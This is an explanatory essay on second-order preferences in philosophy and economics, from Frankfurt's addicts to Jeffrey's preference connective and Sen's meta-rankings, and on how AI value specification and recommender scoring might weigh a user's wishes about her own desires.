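# Second-order preferences and the ranking of human desires in value specification

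## What second-order preferences are and why an AI might need them

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. People prefer tea to coffee, or an evening at home to an evening out, and some would also prefer to have different tastes, or to act on a preference that their other preferences usually override. Philosophers took up the subject in the early 1970s in a debate about free will, and economists have used it to describe weakness of will and moral commitment. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up later for a practical reason, because anyone who builds a machine to give people what they want has to decide what a person wants when that person's desires conflict.

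Suppose Ana watches videos on her phone late at night. Whenever one ends, she prefers watching the next one to going to sleep, but she wishes she didn't have that preference. Nobody is forcing her to keep watching, and she knows how tired she will be in the morning.

Ana's preference for the video over sleep is a first-order preference, meaning a preference between things or actions. Her wish that she preferred sleep at midnight is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which first-order preferences to have or act on.

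Many philosophers write of desires here, where economists write of preferences. A desire has a single object, while a preference compares alternatives, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Ana's preference can therefore be read as ranking her desire for the video above her desire for sleep. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the language of desires when he introduced a narrower term, the second-order volition, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Ana has one if she wants her desire for sleep to be what makes her put the phone down, but not if she merely wishes she felt sleepier.

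Writers on AI often use the broader term "meta-preference" for any preference about preferences, including preferences about how to combine or change them. Franklin and colleagues treat "meta-preference" and "second-order preference" as synonyms, and add "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference comes about. Ana might be glad to lose her taste for late videos by taking up running, but furious if the app removed it with subliminal messages, even though she would end up wanting the same things either way.

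### Frankfurt's addicts and his physician

Frankfurt wanted to know what sets persons apart from other creatures that have desires and make choices. His answer depends on his idea of the will, which is the desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. Ana wants several things at midnight, but her will is the desire that keeps her watching. Frankfurt illustrates his answer with three drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and cannot resist it.

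The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he always loses to the craving, though he tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants the desire to refrain to be his will, so he is not neutral between the two desires. Frankfurt holds that in forming this second-order volition, the addict identifies with the desire to refrain, taking it as his own and experiencing the craving as an outside force. He can then meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will.

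The wanton addict may have the same pair of desires, but he never considers which one he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them moves it. A wanton addict may still reason well and plan carefully how to get the drug. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and he allows that adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton lacks second-order volitions, though in principle it could still have second-order desires of a weaker kind.

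The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free in Frankfurt's sense, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he still takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

We could not tell these men apart from a list of doses and dates, though the unwilling addict's attempts to quit might identify him. Like him, Ana has a desire she would prefer not to have, but nothing in her case implies that she could not stop. A neighbour who watches the same videos at the same hour and likes being a night owl is like the willing addict, and a toddler with a tablet is a wanton.

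Frankfurt's example of a physician shows that a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. The physician treats drug addicts by psychotherapy and believes he would help them better if he understood what it is like to desire the drug, so he wants to desire it. He wants a real inclination to take the drug, not just the sensations that come with one. But he does not want to act on that inclination, and he may have no desire for the drug itself. He might sensibly lock the supply away before the craving starts. If a colleague injected him with the drug now, that might not satisfy any part of his wish.

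A person may want to want something and still turn it down if offered it. An assistant that treated every wish for a desire as a request for the thing desired would give a drug to a physician who wants only to know what craving it feels like.

Second-order volitions differ from other second-order desires because, according to Frankfurt, a person cannot coherently want a desire to move her to act unless she already has that desire, at least in ordinary cases. If Ana wants her desire for sleep to win, she already wants to sleep, but she wants to watch the next video more. If she had no desire for sleep and only wished for one, she would have a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

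Some definitions exclude the physician. *Preference over preferences*, a 2025 paper by the economist Junhyun Ji, uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. Ana fits this definition because she would prefer to be giving up the video willingly, but the physician does not, because he means to avoid behaving like someone who wants the drug. The wider definition, which covers preferences about what to want as well as about what to act on, includes both.

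### What second-order preferences are not

Ana's preference for being rested tomorrow is still first-order, because it is about how things go for her and not about what she wants. Economists usually describe someone like her as torn between the short term and the long term. In *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, Ostapiuk (2022) discusses present bias, the tendency to favour whatever is close at hand, and argues that economists who encounter it must make a normative decision between a person's short-term and long-term selves. A second-order preference is the person's own view about that choice. Franklin and colleagues rightly distinguish the conflict between long-term goals and short-term pleasures from people's further preferences about which should take priority and what should be sacrificed for it.

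A second-order preference can also favour the short term. A man who saves every penny may wish that he cared less about his pension and more about tonight's dinner. In Ana's case, we can test whether her complaint is only about being tired tomorrow by imagining a pill that leaves her fully rested however late she stays up. If she would then watch happily, her complaint was only about tomorrow. If she would still wish that the next video tempted her less, she has a second-order preference that has nothing to do with sleep. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across both time horizons and levels of abstraction, and these two dimensions are worth keeping separate.

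Evidence about self-control often fails to distinguish second-order preferences from competing first-order desires. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on algorithmic feeds, describes an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Brown connects this with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of his desire for the drug. That may be right for many participants, but the figures fit equally well with people who didn't object to their desire to use their phones and just wanted more time for other things.

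Moral beliefs are also closely related to second-order preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), a formal study of how an agent might revise a preference ordering, groups moral commitments, "ethical" preferences, weakness of will and Frankfurt's volitions together as conflicts in which one preference seems to have priority over another. The grouping makes sense for modelling revision, but it hides a difference that matters for Ana, who sees nothing immoral in watching videos. Frankfurt says explicitly that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance and that a person may form them capriciously. Someone can also believe that eating meat is wrong and still be quite content with his appetite for it. Sometimes a moral belief and a second-order preference do coincide. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who find racist instincts in themselves and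 want to be rid of them.

Finally, Ana might wish that her brother cared less about football. This is also a preference about a preference, but the preference she wants to change is someone else's. If a system gave this wish the same weight as her wish about her own evenings, it would give her a say over her brother as well as herself. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises the closely related worry that a system that automatically counts preferences about other people's conduct, such as their sexuality or private behaviour, may restrict those people's freedom or happiness.

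### Value specification and the choice a designer has to make

Value specification means stating or constructing what an AI system should take a person or group to want. It is one part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical question, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. Value specification mainly concerns the normative question, although Gabriel doubts that the two can be cleanly separated, since the methods engineers use may limit the values they can encode.

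*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and questions a common view that a system aligned to a single person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. This view doesn't settle what a designer should build for Ana, who wants to watch the next video but also wants not to want it, because satisfying either preference could count as giving her what she wants. A system that copies her clicks will start the next video, while one that follows her stated wish might stop at eleven and ask her to confirm before playing anything more.

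The weights in a recommender system, the software that picks the posts or videos a user sees next, make the choice visible. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring rule from work by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022):

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user stays on an item. The positive terms predict what the user will do, and the negative terms lower the ranking of kinds of content that the platform wants to show less. Nothing in the rule represents what Ana wishes she wanted. Suppose a designer added one more term, − w · Pr(Ana wishes she did not want this). With w at zero, the system ranks videos as before, so a designer who never considers the question has in effect chosen zero. With a very large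 w, her wish decides the ranking whenever the system is confident of it. Values in between determine how much her wish counts against her predicted behaviour.

The usual tests of such systems implicitly favour clicks over stated wishes. In 2022 Franklin and colleagues reported that platforms had largely dropped systems that relied on users' ratings, because these were worse at predicting what users would do. Clicks have a large advantage on that test because they are themselves behaviour. But people also misreport what they want, and the phrasing of a question can sway their answer. Ana may say she wants to sleep more partly because it sounds respectable. Philosophers dispute whether her wish represents her any better than her clicks do, and observing her behaviour cannot by itself settle the question.

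Gabriel lists six things designers might align an AI system with, mainly considering the case of one person and one machine. Second-order preferences are not a separate item on the list, but Ana's conflict comes up again under nearly every item.

If the target is Ana's instructions, the system does what she tells it to do. Gabriel worries that such a system will take instructions too literally, which is what ruined King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Ana's instructions also conflict. At noon she says "don't let me watch past eleven", and at midnight she says "play the next one", so somebody has to write a rule for which instruction stands. The next target, expressed intentions, requires the system to understand what she means by her words. A better grasp of language will not help here, because at midnight she means exactly what she says.

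Revealed preferences are preferences inferred from what a person chooses, and judging by how Ana spends her evenings, she prefers the video. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future, and that people who have had little may learn to want less. Using revealed preferences does not always avoid the conflict either. If Ana installs an app at noon that locks her phone at eleven, that is also a choice, and the designer must decide how to interpret it alongside her evening choices.

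Ana's informed preferences are those she would have if she were rational and had the relevant information. But she already knows the harm staying up will do her. Gabriel uses "rational" here to mean choosing means that suit one's ends, and, as David Hume held, a person can be rational in this sense whatever her ends are, even if they are harmful. The designer therefore still has to specify whether the idealised Ana keeps her craving, her wish to be without it, or both.

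A system aligned with Ana's interests would do what is objectively best for her. Gabriel includes both health and autonomy in well-being. Concern for her health suggests sending her to bed, but respect for her autonomy might not. Such a system could ignore her second-order preference. If lack of sleep harms Ana and her night-owl neighbour equally, a system that considers only health would treat them alike, even though Ana regrets staying up late and her neighbour enjoys it.

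With the last target, values, the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours an approach of this kind, with principles that combine some user direction with fixed constraints. Few moral codes have a rule about watching videos late at night, but many people accept a duty to respect a person's own decisions. A designer who built that duty into the system would still have to settle whether Ana's decision is the one she makes at midnight or the one she wishes she would make.

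## The view that second-order wants speak for the person

On the hierarchical view, Ana's decision is the one she wishes she would make. The view sorts desires into levels, with desires for things and actions at the bottom and desires about those desires above them. Its holders claim that a person takes a side in her own conflicts by forming a second-order volition. The desire she backs then represents her, and the one she rejects does not, even when she acts on it. Holders of the view need not think that the upper levels are stronger, wiser or morally better.

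### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt begins his 1971 essay by objecting to P. F. Strawson's use of the word "person" for anything that has both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics. Many animals have both, Frankfurt argues, and applying the word to them wastes a useful term. He wants to reserve it for beings with the attributes that concern us most about ourselves, and he allows that another species might have these attributes and that some human beings might lack them.

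Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are what set persons apart, since other animals also have desires and make choices, and some even seem to deliberate first. He thinks persons must be able to reason too, because otherwise they could not become critically aware of what moves them. But reason isn't enough, since wantons can also reason. He admits that drawing the line at second-order volitions is somewhat arbitrary, because a creature with only second-order desires would still differ greatly from a brute animal, and for some purposes we might want to call it a person.

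He then uses the same idea to explain free will. According to a long tradition, people are free when they can do what they want. Frankfurt thinks this captures part of free action but not free will. An animal may be free to run in any direction it likes, but we don't say it has free will. A person can also lose freedom of action and keep freedom of the will. If the network fails at midnight and Ana hasn't noticed, she is no longer free to watch the next video, but she can still form her desires and make up her mind as before.

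Frankfurt applies the traditional formula for freedom to desires themselves. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will is roughly the freedom to be moved to act by the desires one wants to be moved by. Ana has freedom of action at midnight, because nobody is making her watch, but she doesn't have the will she wants. Whether she lacks a free will or merely fails to use it depends on whether she could have made her desire for sleep the one that moved her.

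Frankfurt thinks any theory of free will should explain why we don't attribute it to animals and why we want it for ourselves. Roderick Chisholm had argued that a free action begins with an event caused by the agent and not by any earlier event. Frankfurt replies that a rabbit might do this too when it moves its leg, and that Chisholm gives no reason to care about being able to do it. People do care whether the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. Having the will they want satisfies their second-order desires, and without it they may feel like bystanders to the forces that move them.

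The unwilling addict calls his craving a force other than his own. This looks false, since nobody else has the craving, and Frankfurt agrees that both of the addict's desires are literally his. Scanlon quotes another passage in which Frankfurt compares events in the mind with movements of the body. If a man's arm jerks in a spasm, the movement is his, but he did not make it. Frankfurt thinks a passion can also belong to someone in this thin sense, while he is passive towards it.

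The 1971 argument uses second-order volitions to identify which desires are like spasms, since the comparison alone doesn't. The addict wants his desire to refrain to prevail, so he loses when the craving moves him anyway. The wanton can neither win nor lose, because he doesn't care which desire prevails. The hierarchical view is most convincing here. The two men might have the same first-order desires in the same order of strength, and a list of those desires would leave out the fact that one man was defeated.

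Taking sides in this way need not involve a struggle, or even much thought. Some people want to be kind and are naturally moved by kindness, and Frankfurt counts them as having the same freedom that others have to fight for. They all need a capacity that Frankfurt (2005) described again in his Tanner Lectures, the ability to detach ourselves from what is going on in our minds and then approve or disapprove of what we notice ourselves feeling.

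### Dworkin on autonomy and Lewis on valuing

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to explain autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he treats it as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. His example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When the Sirens sing, the crew frustrate his strongest desire, but Dworkin thinks they are helping him run his own life, because he asked them beforehand not to let that desire govern him.

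Dworkin also cared about how people acquire their higher-order attitudes. In the 1970s he added a condition he called procedural independence, which excludes endorsement that someone else has produced by manipulation or deception. Frankfurt's essay contains no such condition. Frankfurt thinks someone else might be responsible for a person's having free will. He imagines that somebody has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and holds that both of them may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. If an app slowly taught Ana to approve of her late nights, Dworkin's condition would give her a reason to discount that approval, but Frankfurt's account would not.

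David Lewis applies the two-level structure to value in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989; online 2009). He proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and rejects the view that it is to believe the thing is good. On his account, Ana values sleep, although at midnight she wants it less than she wants the video. Her night-owl neighbour, who is glad to want the videos, values them.

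Frankfurt's physician desires to desire the drug, but only so that he can treat his patients better, and it would be odd to say that he values the drug. We can avoid this implication of the formula by counting only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake.

One good reason to define valuing by second-order desires, and not by higher ones, is that people sometimes wish they valued different things. Suppose a miser wants money and is glad that he wants it, but wishes he were someone who would be glad to want to give it away. If valuing is fixed at the second order, he values money and has a third-order desire to value generosity. If we instead define valuing by a person's highest-order desire, his wish means that he already values generosity, and we can no longer say that he wishes he valued it. This is a reason to reserve the word "valuing" for one level, but it doesn't show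 that the miser's second-order desire speaks for him any more than his third-order desire does.

### The regress

Suppose that Ana's desire for sleep speaks for her because she has a second-order volition in its favour. That volition is also a desire. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, then that desire needs the backing of a fourth, and so on without end, and Ana never takes a side. If the series stops somewhere, the highest desire speaks for her without any backing. But then lack of backing is no longer a reason to deny that her first-order desire to watch the next video speaks for her too.

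Gary Watson gave the difficulty its standard form in *Free Agency* (1975). He asks whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order desires. Ana might want her desire for sleep to win because she would like to be disciplined, and her desire for the video to win because she would like to be spontaneous, without caring which of these second-order desires prevails. Watson reads Frankfurt as holding that to identify with a desire is to have a volition about it of a higher order than any volition about its rival. He replies that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders".

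Frankfurt's defenders can reply that if Ana also wanted a snack at midnight, that desire would compete with her others, while her wish that the desire for sleep should win is about the competition itself. But a football fan's hopes are also about the match, and they don't decide the score. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), an essay on Frankfurt's later replies, Peeters explains the problem as an ambiguity in the word "higher". A second-order desire is higher because it has another desire as its object, but Frankfurt's view also requires it to have higher authority.

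Frankfurt acknowledged in the original essay that people can be as conflicted about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones. If Ana can't resolve the conflict between discipline and spontaneity, Frankfurt would say she is in danger of having no second-order volition at all. In a severe case, the conflict may paralyse her, or her desires may move her without her taking part. The regress is a deeper worry than such conflict, because it arises even when a person has just one second-order desire and nothing opposes it.

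### Frankfurt's three replies

The 1971 essay already contains an answer to the regress. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the series of higher-order desires, though he thinks common sense and perhaps fatigue keep people from extending it indefinitely. He also thinks the series can end at a point that isn't arbitrary, because when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. He imagines a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, the man can properly insist that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thinks it hardly matters whether we say that the commitment generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes asking about them pointless.

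Watson objects that if a decisive commitment only stops someone from asking further questions, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If the commitment does something more, then the commitment gives a desire its standing, and the order of desires is secondary. We could also commit ourselves directly to a course of action without forming a desire about our desires, and Watson thinks people usually do this. His own account traces what a person most wants to her values.

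In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper argues that a person can't close a question simply by deciding to, because an unresolved or suspect matter will still raise questions for a discerning observer. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds the 1971 solution makeshift and objects that Frankfurt never explains what makes the higher-level endorsement binding. I think these objections succeed against the 1971 version. A person can commit herself decisively out of fatigue or vanity, or because she has thought the matter through, and calling the commitment "decisive" doesn't distinguish these cases.

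Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). Peeters reports that he conceded his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", but he denied that the stopping point had to be arbitrary. He compared it to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always check the total again. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but if she has no conflicting results and no reason to expect any, she has a good reason to stop because further checking would be futile. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt about which one she wants to act on. She is then wholehearted, and her decision makes the desire fully her own.

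This is a better answer, because it explains how stopping can be reasonable. But the comparison fails where Frankfurt most needs it. A sum has a correct total, and someone's decision to stop checking does not make her answer correct, whereas Frankfurt holds that a decision about desires partly makes the person who she is. If Ana is confident that sleep is better for her, then her decision speaks for her because of a judgement about what is good, as Watson said it should. If she is confident of nothing beyond her own decision, we can ask again why that decision speaks for her. Peeters notes that deciding is itself an act, and that we can ask of any act whether the person stands behind it. By 1992 Frankfurt agreed that the 1987 account had not removed the threat of a regress.

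The 1987 reply also relies heavily on the word "external". In Frankfurt's example, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but notices in himself a jealous wish to injure him. By deciding to give the compliment, the man is supposed to make the jealousy external to himself. He may go on feeling it, but the conflict is now between him and the jealousy rather than between two desires that both speak for him. Peeters retells the story with a student who compliments a rival because he doesn't want to look like a bad loser. In that version, the desire the student disowns may reveal more about him than the one he embraces.

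Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, make a similar point about an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to drink not to move her. The desire may still be a central part of who she is, and she could not honestly disown it. They accept that the hierarchical account may describe the desires a person willingly owns, which is a fair limit on the claim. Ana's craving for videos can be a real and lasting part of her even if she doesn't want anyone to act on it.

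The philosopher David Velleman thought that disowning a desire could do harm. He used Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. In Velleman's view, as Peeters explains it, the patient fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from the hatred, which is what Frankfurt recommends for ambivalence. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas someone who rejects a desire in his sense knows that she has it. This answer seems right about the Rat Man, but it doesn't show that people are better off when they treat a persistent desire as foreign to them.

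In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt stopped looking for an act that could end the series and described a state instead. A person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction, as quoted by Peeters, is the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the condition of one's mind. It requires no belief that things are satisfactory, no feeling of approval and no intention to leave things alone. If it required any of these, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and the regress would start again. Satisfaction adds no new attitude, so the regress stops.

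This reply stops the regress, but it also admits people whom the hierarchical view was supposed to exclude. Suppose that after ten years of failing to resist the videos on her phone, Ana concludes that wanting them is easier than fighting the desire. She now wants that desire to move her, and she is too worn down to feel any urge to reconsider. By the 1992 test, the desire for the videos speaks for her. Peeters raises this objection in terms of resignation, depression and ennui, and adds that the test fits badly with Frankfurt's own view that autonomy means being active in one's motives.

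Inattentive people pose a slightly different problem. Someone might have picked up a wish to be hard-working from her parents and never thought about it since, so she has no inclination to change it. Frankfurt tries to exclude her by requiring that the absence of any urge to change not be "wantonly unselfconscious". Peeters doubts that an absence can be reflective, but it can be in a modest sense, if the person has examined her desires and found no urge to change them. This condition doesn't exclude Ana after her ten years of failure, however, because she has examined her desires every night. Sayre-McCord and Smith point out that a higher-order desire may also be arbitrary, or unconnected with the person's values, even if she has no objection to it at any higher level.

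### What an AI would do for Ana

An AI that followed the hierarchical view would first have to find out whether Ana has a second-order volition or merely wishes she felt sleepier. If she wants her desire for sleep to determine what she does, the AI should favor that desire, however many videos she has watched this week. Its scoring rule for recommended videos should give her second-order volition a very large weight instead of counting it as one more want alongside her clicks.

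The view would also affect how the AI helps. If the phone locks at eleven, Ana stops watching because she has to, and her desire for sleep may not have moved her to stop. In Frankfurt's terms, she may still not have the will she wants. An app that switched off autoplay and offered less tempting videos late at night would come closer to giving her that will, because her desire for sleep would be more likely to move her. The lock is easier to defend with Dworkin's example of Odysseus. If Ana chose the lock after thinking about her evenings, the AI that keeps the phone locked at midnight is carrying out her plan, as Odysseus's crew carried out his.

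Changing Ana's wish and leaving her craving alone would also bring her desires into line. *It's Easy Being Free* uses this possibility as an objection to Frankfurt-style theories of free will. An agent whose desires conflict could revise her second-order volitions to fit what she already does, and this could even be the more rational course, since those volitions may respond more readily to reasons. The paper concludes that free will would then be too easy to obtain. An AI could give Ana the same kind of harmony by persuading her that she is a night owl. A defender of the hierarchical view can object only by treating her current volition as the instruction, rather than treating agreement between the levels as the goal. Even then, the view gives no grounds for objecting to the result once the persuasion has worked, unless we add something like Dworkin's condition on how she came to approve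 of her desire.

Ana may have no second-order volition about much of what she does, so the AI would have none to follow. It could fall back on her ordinary preferences, or ask her. Asking about everything would be a mistake, because Frankfurt thinks people can act on the desires they want to act on without stopping to examine them, and that endlessly reviewing one's own desires tends to destroy a person. The case is harder if Ana says at noon that she wants her desire for sleep to win, and says at midnight, just as sincerely, that she is glad to be someone who stays up. Both are second-order volitions, and Frankfurt's account gives the AI no way to choose between them.

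## Writing second-order preferences as rankings of rankings

A designer who wants a machine to use Ana's second-order preferences has to write them in a form that the machine can compare with her other preferences. The usual notation makes this hard. Economists write V > S when someone prefers watching the video to sleeping, and the ">" sign is not part of either option. Piper points out in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that this holds even in the branch of decision theory that builds complicated options out of "and", "or" and "not". Only options can go on either side of the sign, and "V > S" is not an option, so the notation offers no obvious way to write that Ana would like to have a different preference.

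### Jeffrey's connective

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey got round this in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) by treating preference as a connective, a word like "and" or "if" that joins two sentences to make a third. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares this connective with strict implication, which holds between two sentences when the first cannot be true without the second. Because "p pref q" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref".

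Jeffrey's example is a heavy smoker. Let S stand for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain". The smoker has these two preferences:

S pref A

(A pref S) pref (S pref A)

In words, he prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather be someone who prefers abstaining to smoking.

The smoker doesn't contradict himself, even though "A pref S" and "S pref A" both appear. He would if he claimed to have both preferences, since nobody can prefer each of two things to the other at the same time. In the second line, he ranks preferring to abstain above his actual preference for smoking. He isn't claiming to prefer abstaining, just as a poor man who would prefer to be rich isn't claiming to be rich.

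Jeffrey's wider theory of decision explains why such a ranking makes sense. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974) he argues that people rank propositions, and that the person ranking them is part of nature. Ana can therefore rank facts about what she does and wants. Leonard Savage's earlier theory ranked acts, defined as functions from states of nature to consequences, and treated the agent as separate from the nature she acts on.

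We can check with numbers that the two levels fit together. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

des(X) = Σ P(w | X) · des(w)

Suppose that it is five to twelve, and Ana considers four ways that midnight could go.

| What Ana prefers at midnight | What she does | Probability | Desirability |
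|---|---|---|---|
| the video | watches | 0.72 | 6 |
| the video | sleeps | 0.18 | 4 |
| sleep | sleeps | 0.09 | 8 |
| sleep | watches | 0.01 | 2 |

Watching the video comes out at about 5.9 and sleeping at about 5.3, so she prefers watching. Preferring sleep comes out at 7.4 and preferring the video at 5.6, so she would prefer to prefer sleep. Both results come from a single consistent set of numbers.

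They do so only because Ana cares how she comes to be asleep. Going to bed willingly is worth 8 to her, and going to bed while still longing for the phone is worth 4. If watching were worth 6 and sleeping 5 regardless of what she preferred, then preferring sleep would score 5.1 and preferring the video 5.8, and she would be content with the preference she has. Preferring the video would score higher because people usually do what they prefer, and she already likes watching better.

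Alejandro Pérez Carballo raises a general objection of this kind in "Rationality and Second-Order Preferences" (2018), arguing that Jeffrey's model fails because, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. The simple version of his argument doesn't apply to the numbers in the table, since Ana puts some value on the preference itself. Someone who thinks a rational person can't value a preference in itself will need another explanation of the unwilling smoker's complaint.

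### Sen's rankings of whole orderings

Jeffrey's formula for the smoker concerns a single pair of options. If Ana could also read a book, she could satisfy her wish to prefer sleep to the video and still want most of all to read until three. The economist Amartya Sen instead compared whole orderings, which are complete lists of options from best to worst. He set out the idea in "Choice, Orderings, and Morality" (1974) and developed it in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he called a ranking of orderings a "meta-ranking".

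His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two prisoners separately, and each can confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both stay silent. A prisoner who cares only about his own sentence has this ordering:

only I confess > we both stay silent > we both confess > only I stay silent

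Two prisoners with this selfish ordering will both confess. Sen compares it with an "assurance" ordering, which moves joint silence to the top and leaves the rest unchanged. A prisoner with the assurance ordering stays silent if he trusts the other to do the same. Sen also considers an "other-regarding" ordering, in which a prisoner prefers silence whatever the other does. If both prisoners act as though they had this ordering, they get shorter sentences than two selfish prisoners would, so they do better even by the selfish ordering. Sen's moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the selfish ordering last.

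A meta-ranking can therefore compare the orderings that fall short of the ideal, as well as identify the ideal one. Ana might most like to be someone who wants to sleep at eleven, but still prefer wanting one more video to wanting six. Sen thought the technique could express more than moral judgments, including the wish to like vegetarian food more or to enjoy smoking less. Because the technique is this flexible, a moral meta-ranking may not be anyone's second-order preference. A prisoner might accept that the other-regarding ordering is morally best and still be very glad that he doesn't have it.

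Ji objects that Sen technically describes a first-order preference over numbers, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. That seems unfair to Sen, who defines a meta-ranking as an ordering of orderings. The objection would apply to someone who replaced the orderings with moral scores and then ignored the orderings they came from.

The number of orderings is a more serious difficulty. Without ties, n options have n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three options, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes and so 24 orderings, of which Sen ranks three. Ana could easily have ten ways to spend an evening. Ranking all their orderings would take her about 74 million comparisons, even with an efficient sorting method. At one comparison a second, without a break, she would need more than two years.

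A real person's meta-ranking must therefore be partial, with most pairs of orderings left unranked, and Sen expected that meta-rankings would often be incomplete. Ana's wish to prefer sleep to the video leaves gaps even with three options. Three of the six orderings of sleep, book and video put sleep above the video, and her wish doesn't rank those three against one another.

A rule can fill the gaps. Ji derives a complete ranking of rankings from one ideal preference, represented by a function v that gives each option a value. To score a ranking, we go through every pair of options, note which of the two a person with that ranking would pick, and add up the ideal values of the picks. Suppose that Ana's ideal values are 3 for sleep, 2 for the book and 1 for the video. The six rankings then score as follows:

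| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| sleep > book > video | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| sleep > video > book | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
| book > sleep > video | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| book > video > sleep | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| video > sleep > book | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| video > book > sleep | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |

If Ana currently prefers the video to the book and the book to sleep, her ranking is the worst of the six. Raising the value of sleep from 3 to 10 would break both ties. The rule neatly produces a complete meta-ranking from three numbers, but Ana supplied only the numbers. If she likes the idea of being a bit unpredictable, or would hate to be the kind of person who always picks sleep, the rule cannot account for that.

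The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén had earlier proposed a different rule, that a preference is worth more to its owner the more its two options differ in value. Ji illustrates it with a patient whose brain surgery will remove either his preference for water over gasoline or his preference for orange juice over grape juice. When the surgeon asks which he would like to keep, he chooses the one about gasoline, because losing it would be much worse. But Halldén defines the rule only for preferences that the person already has, and Ji objects that this assumes they are already ideal. The rule therefore can't represent Ana's wish to be rid of one of her tastes.

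### When the levels disagree

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has asked what happens when people's first- and second-order preferences conflict. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), he uses Robert Nozick's term "rational integration" for consistency between the two kinds of preference. Stanovich thinks people can criticise their own goals because they can represent a goal to themselves without holding it at that moment.

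In his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, Stanovich discusses John, who prefers to smoke but would prefer to prefer not to. Stanovich suggests that John might then consult a third-order judgement, by asking whether he prefers his wish to be without the craving to the craving itself. John has both, so the question is easiest to understand as asking which he would rather lose. If he would rather lose the craving, the third-order judgement ratifies the second-order one, and he has more reason to see his doctor or keep out of smoky bars. If he would rather lose the wish, he probably won't do much about his smoking, and the wish may fade in time. Either way, his preferences may end up consistent.

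Two of John's levels agree against the third, but a majority is useful evidence when the levels are to some extent independent, and John's may not be. He may have absorbed both his second- and third-order preferences from the same parents, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. The majority also depends on where he stops, since a fourth-order judgement could produce a tie, and the regress that troubled Frankfurt gives John no natural stopping point. Stanovich thinks that three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people, but that is a limit on what people can keep in their heads and has no bearing on which side is right.

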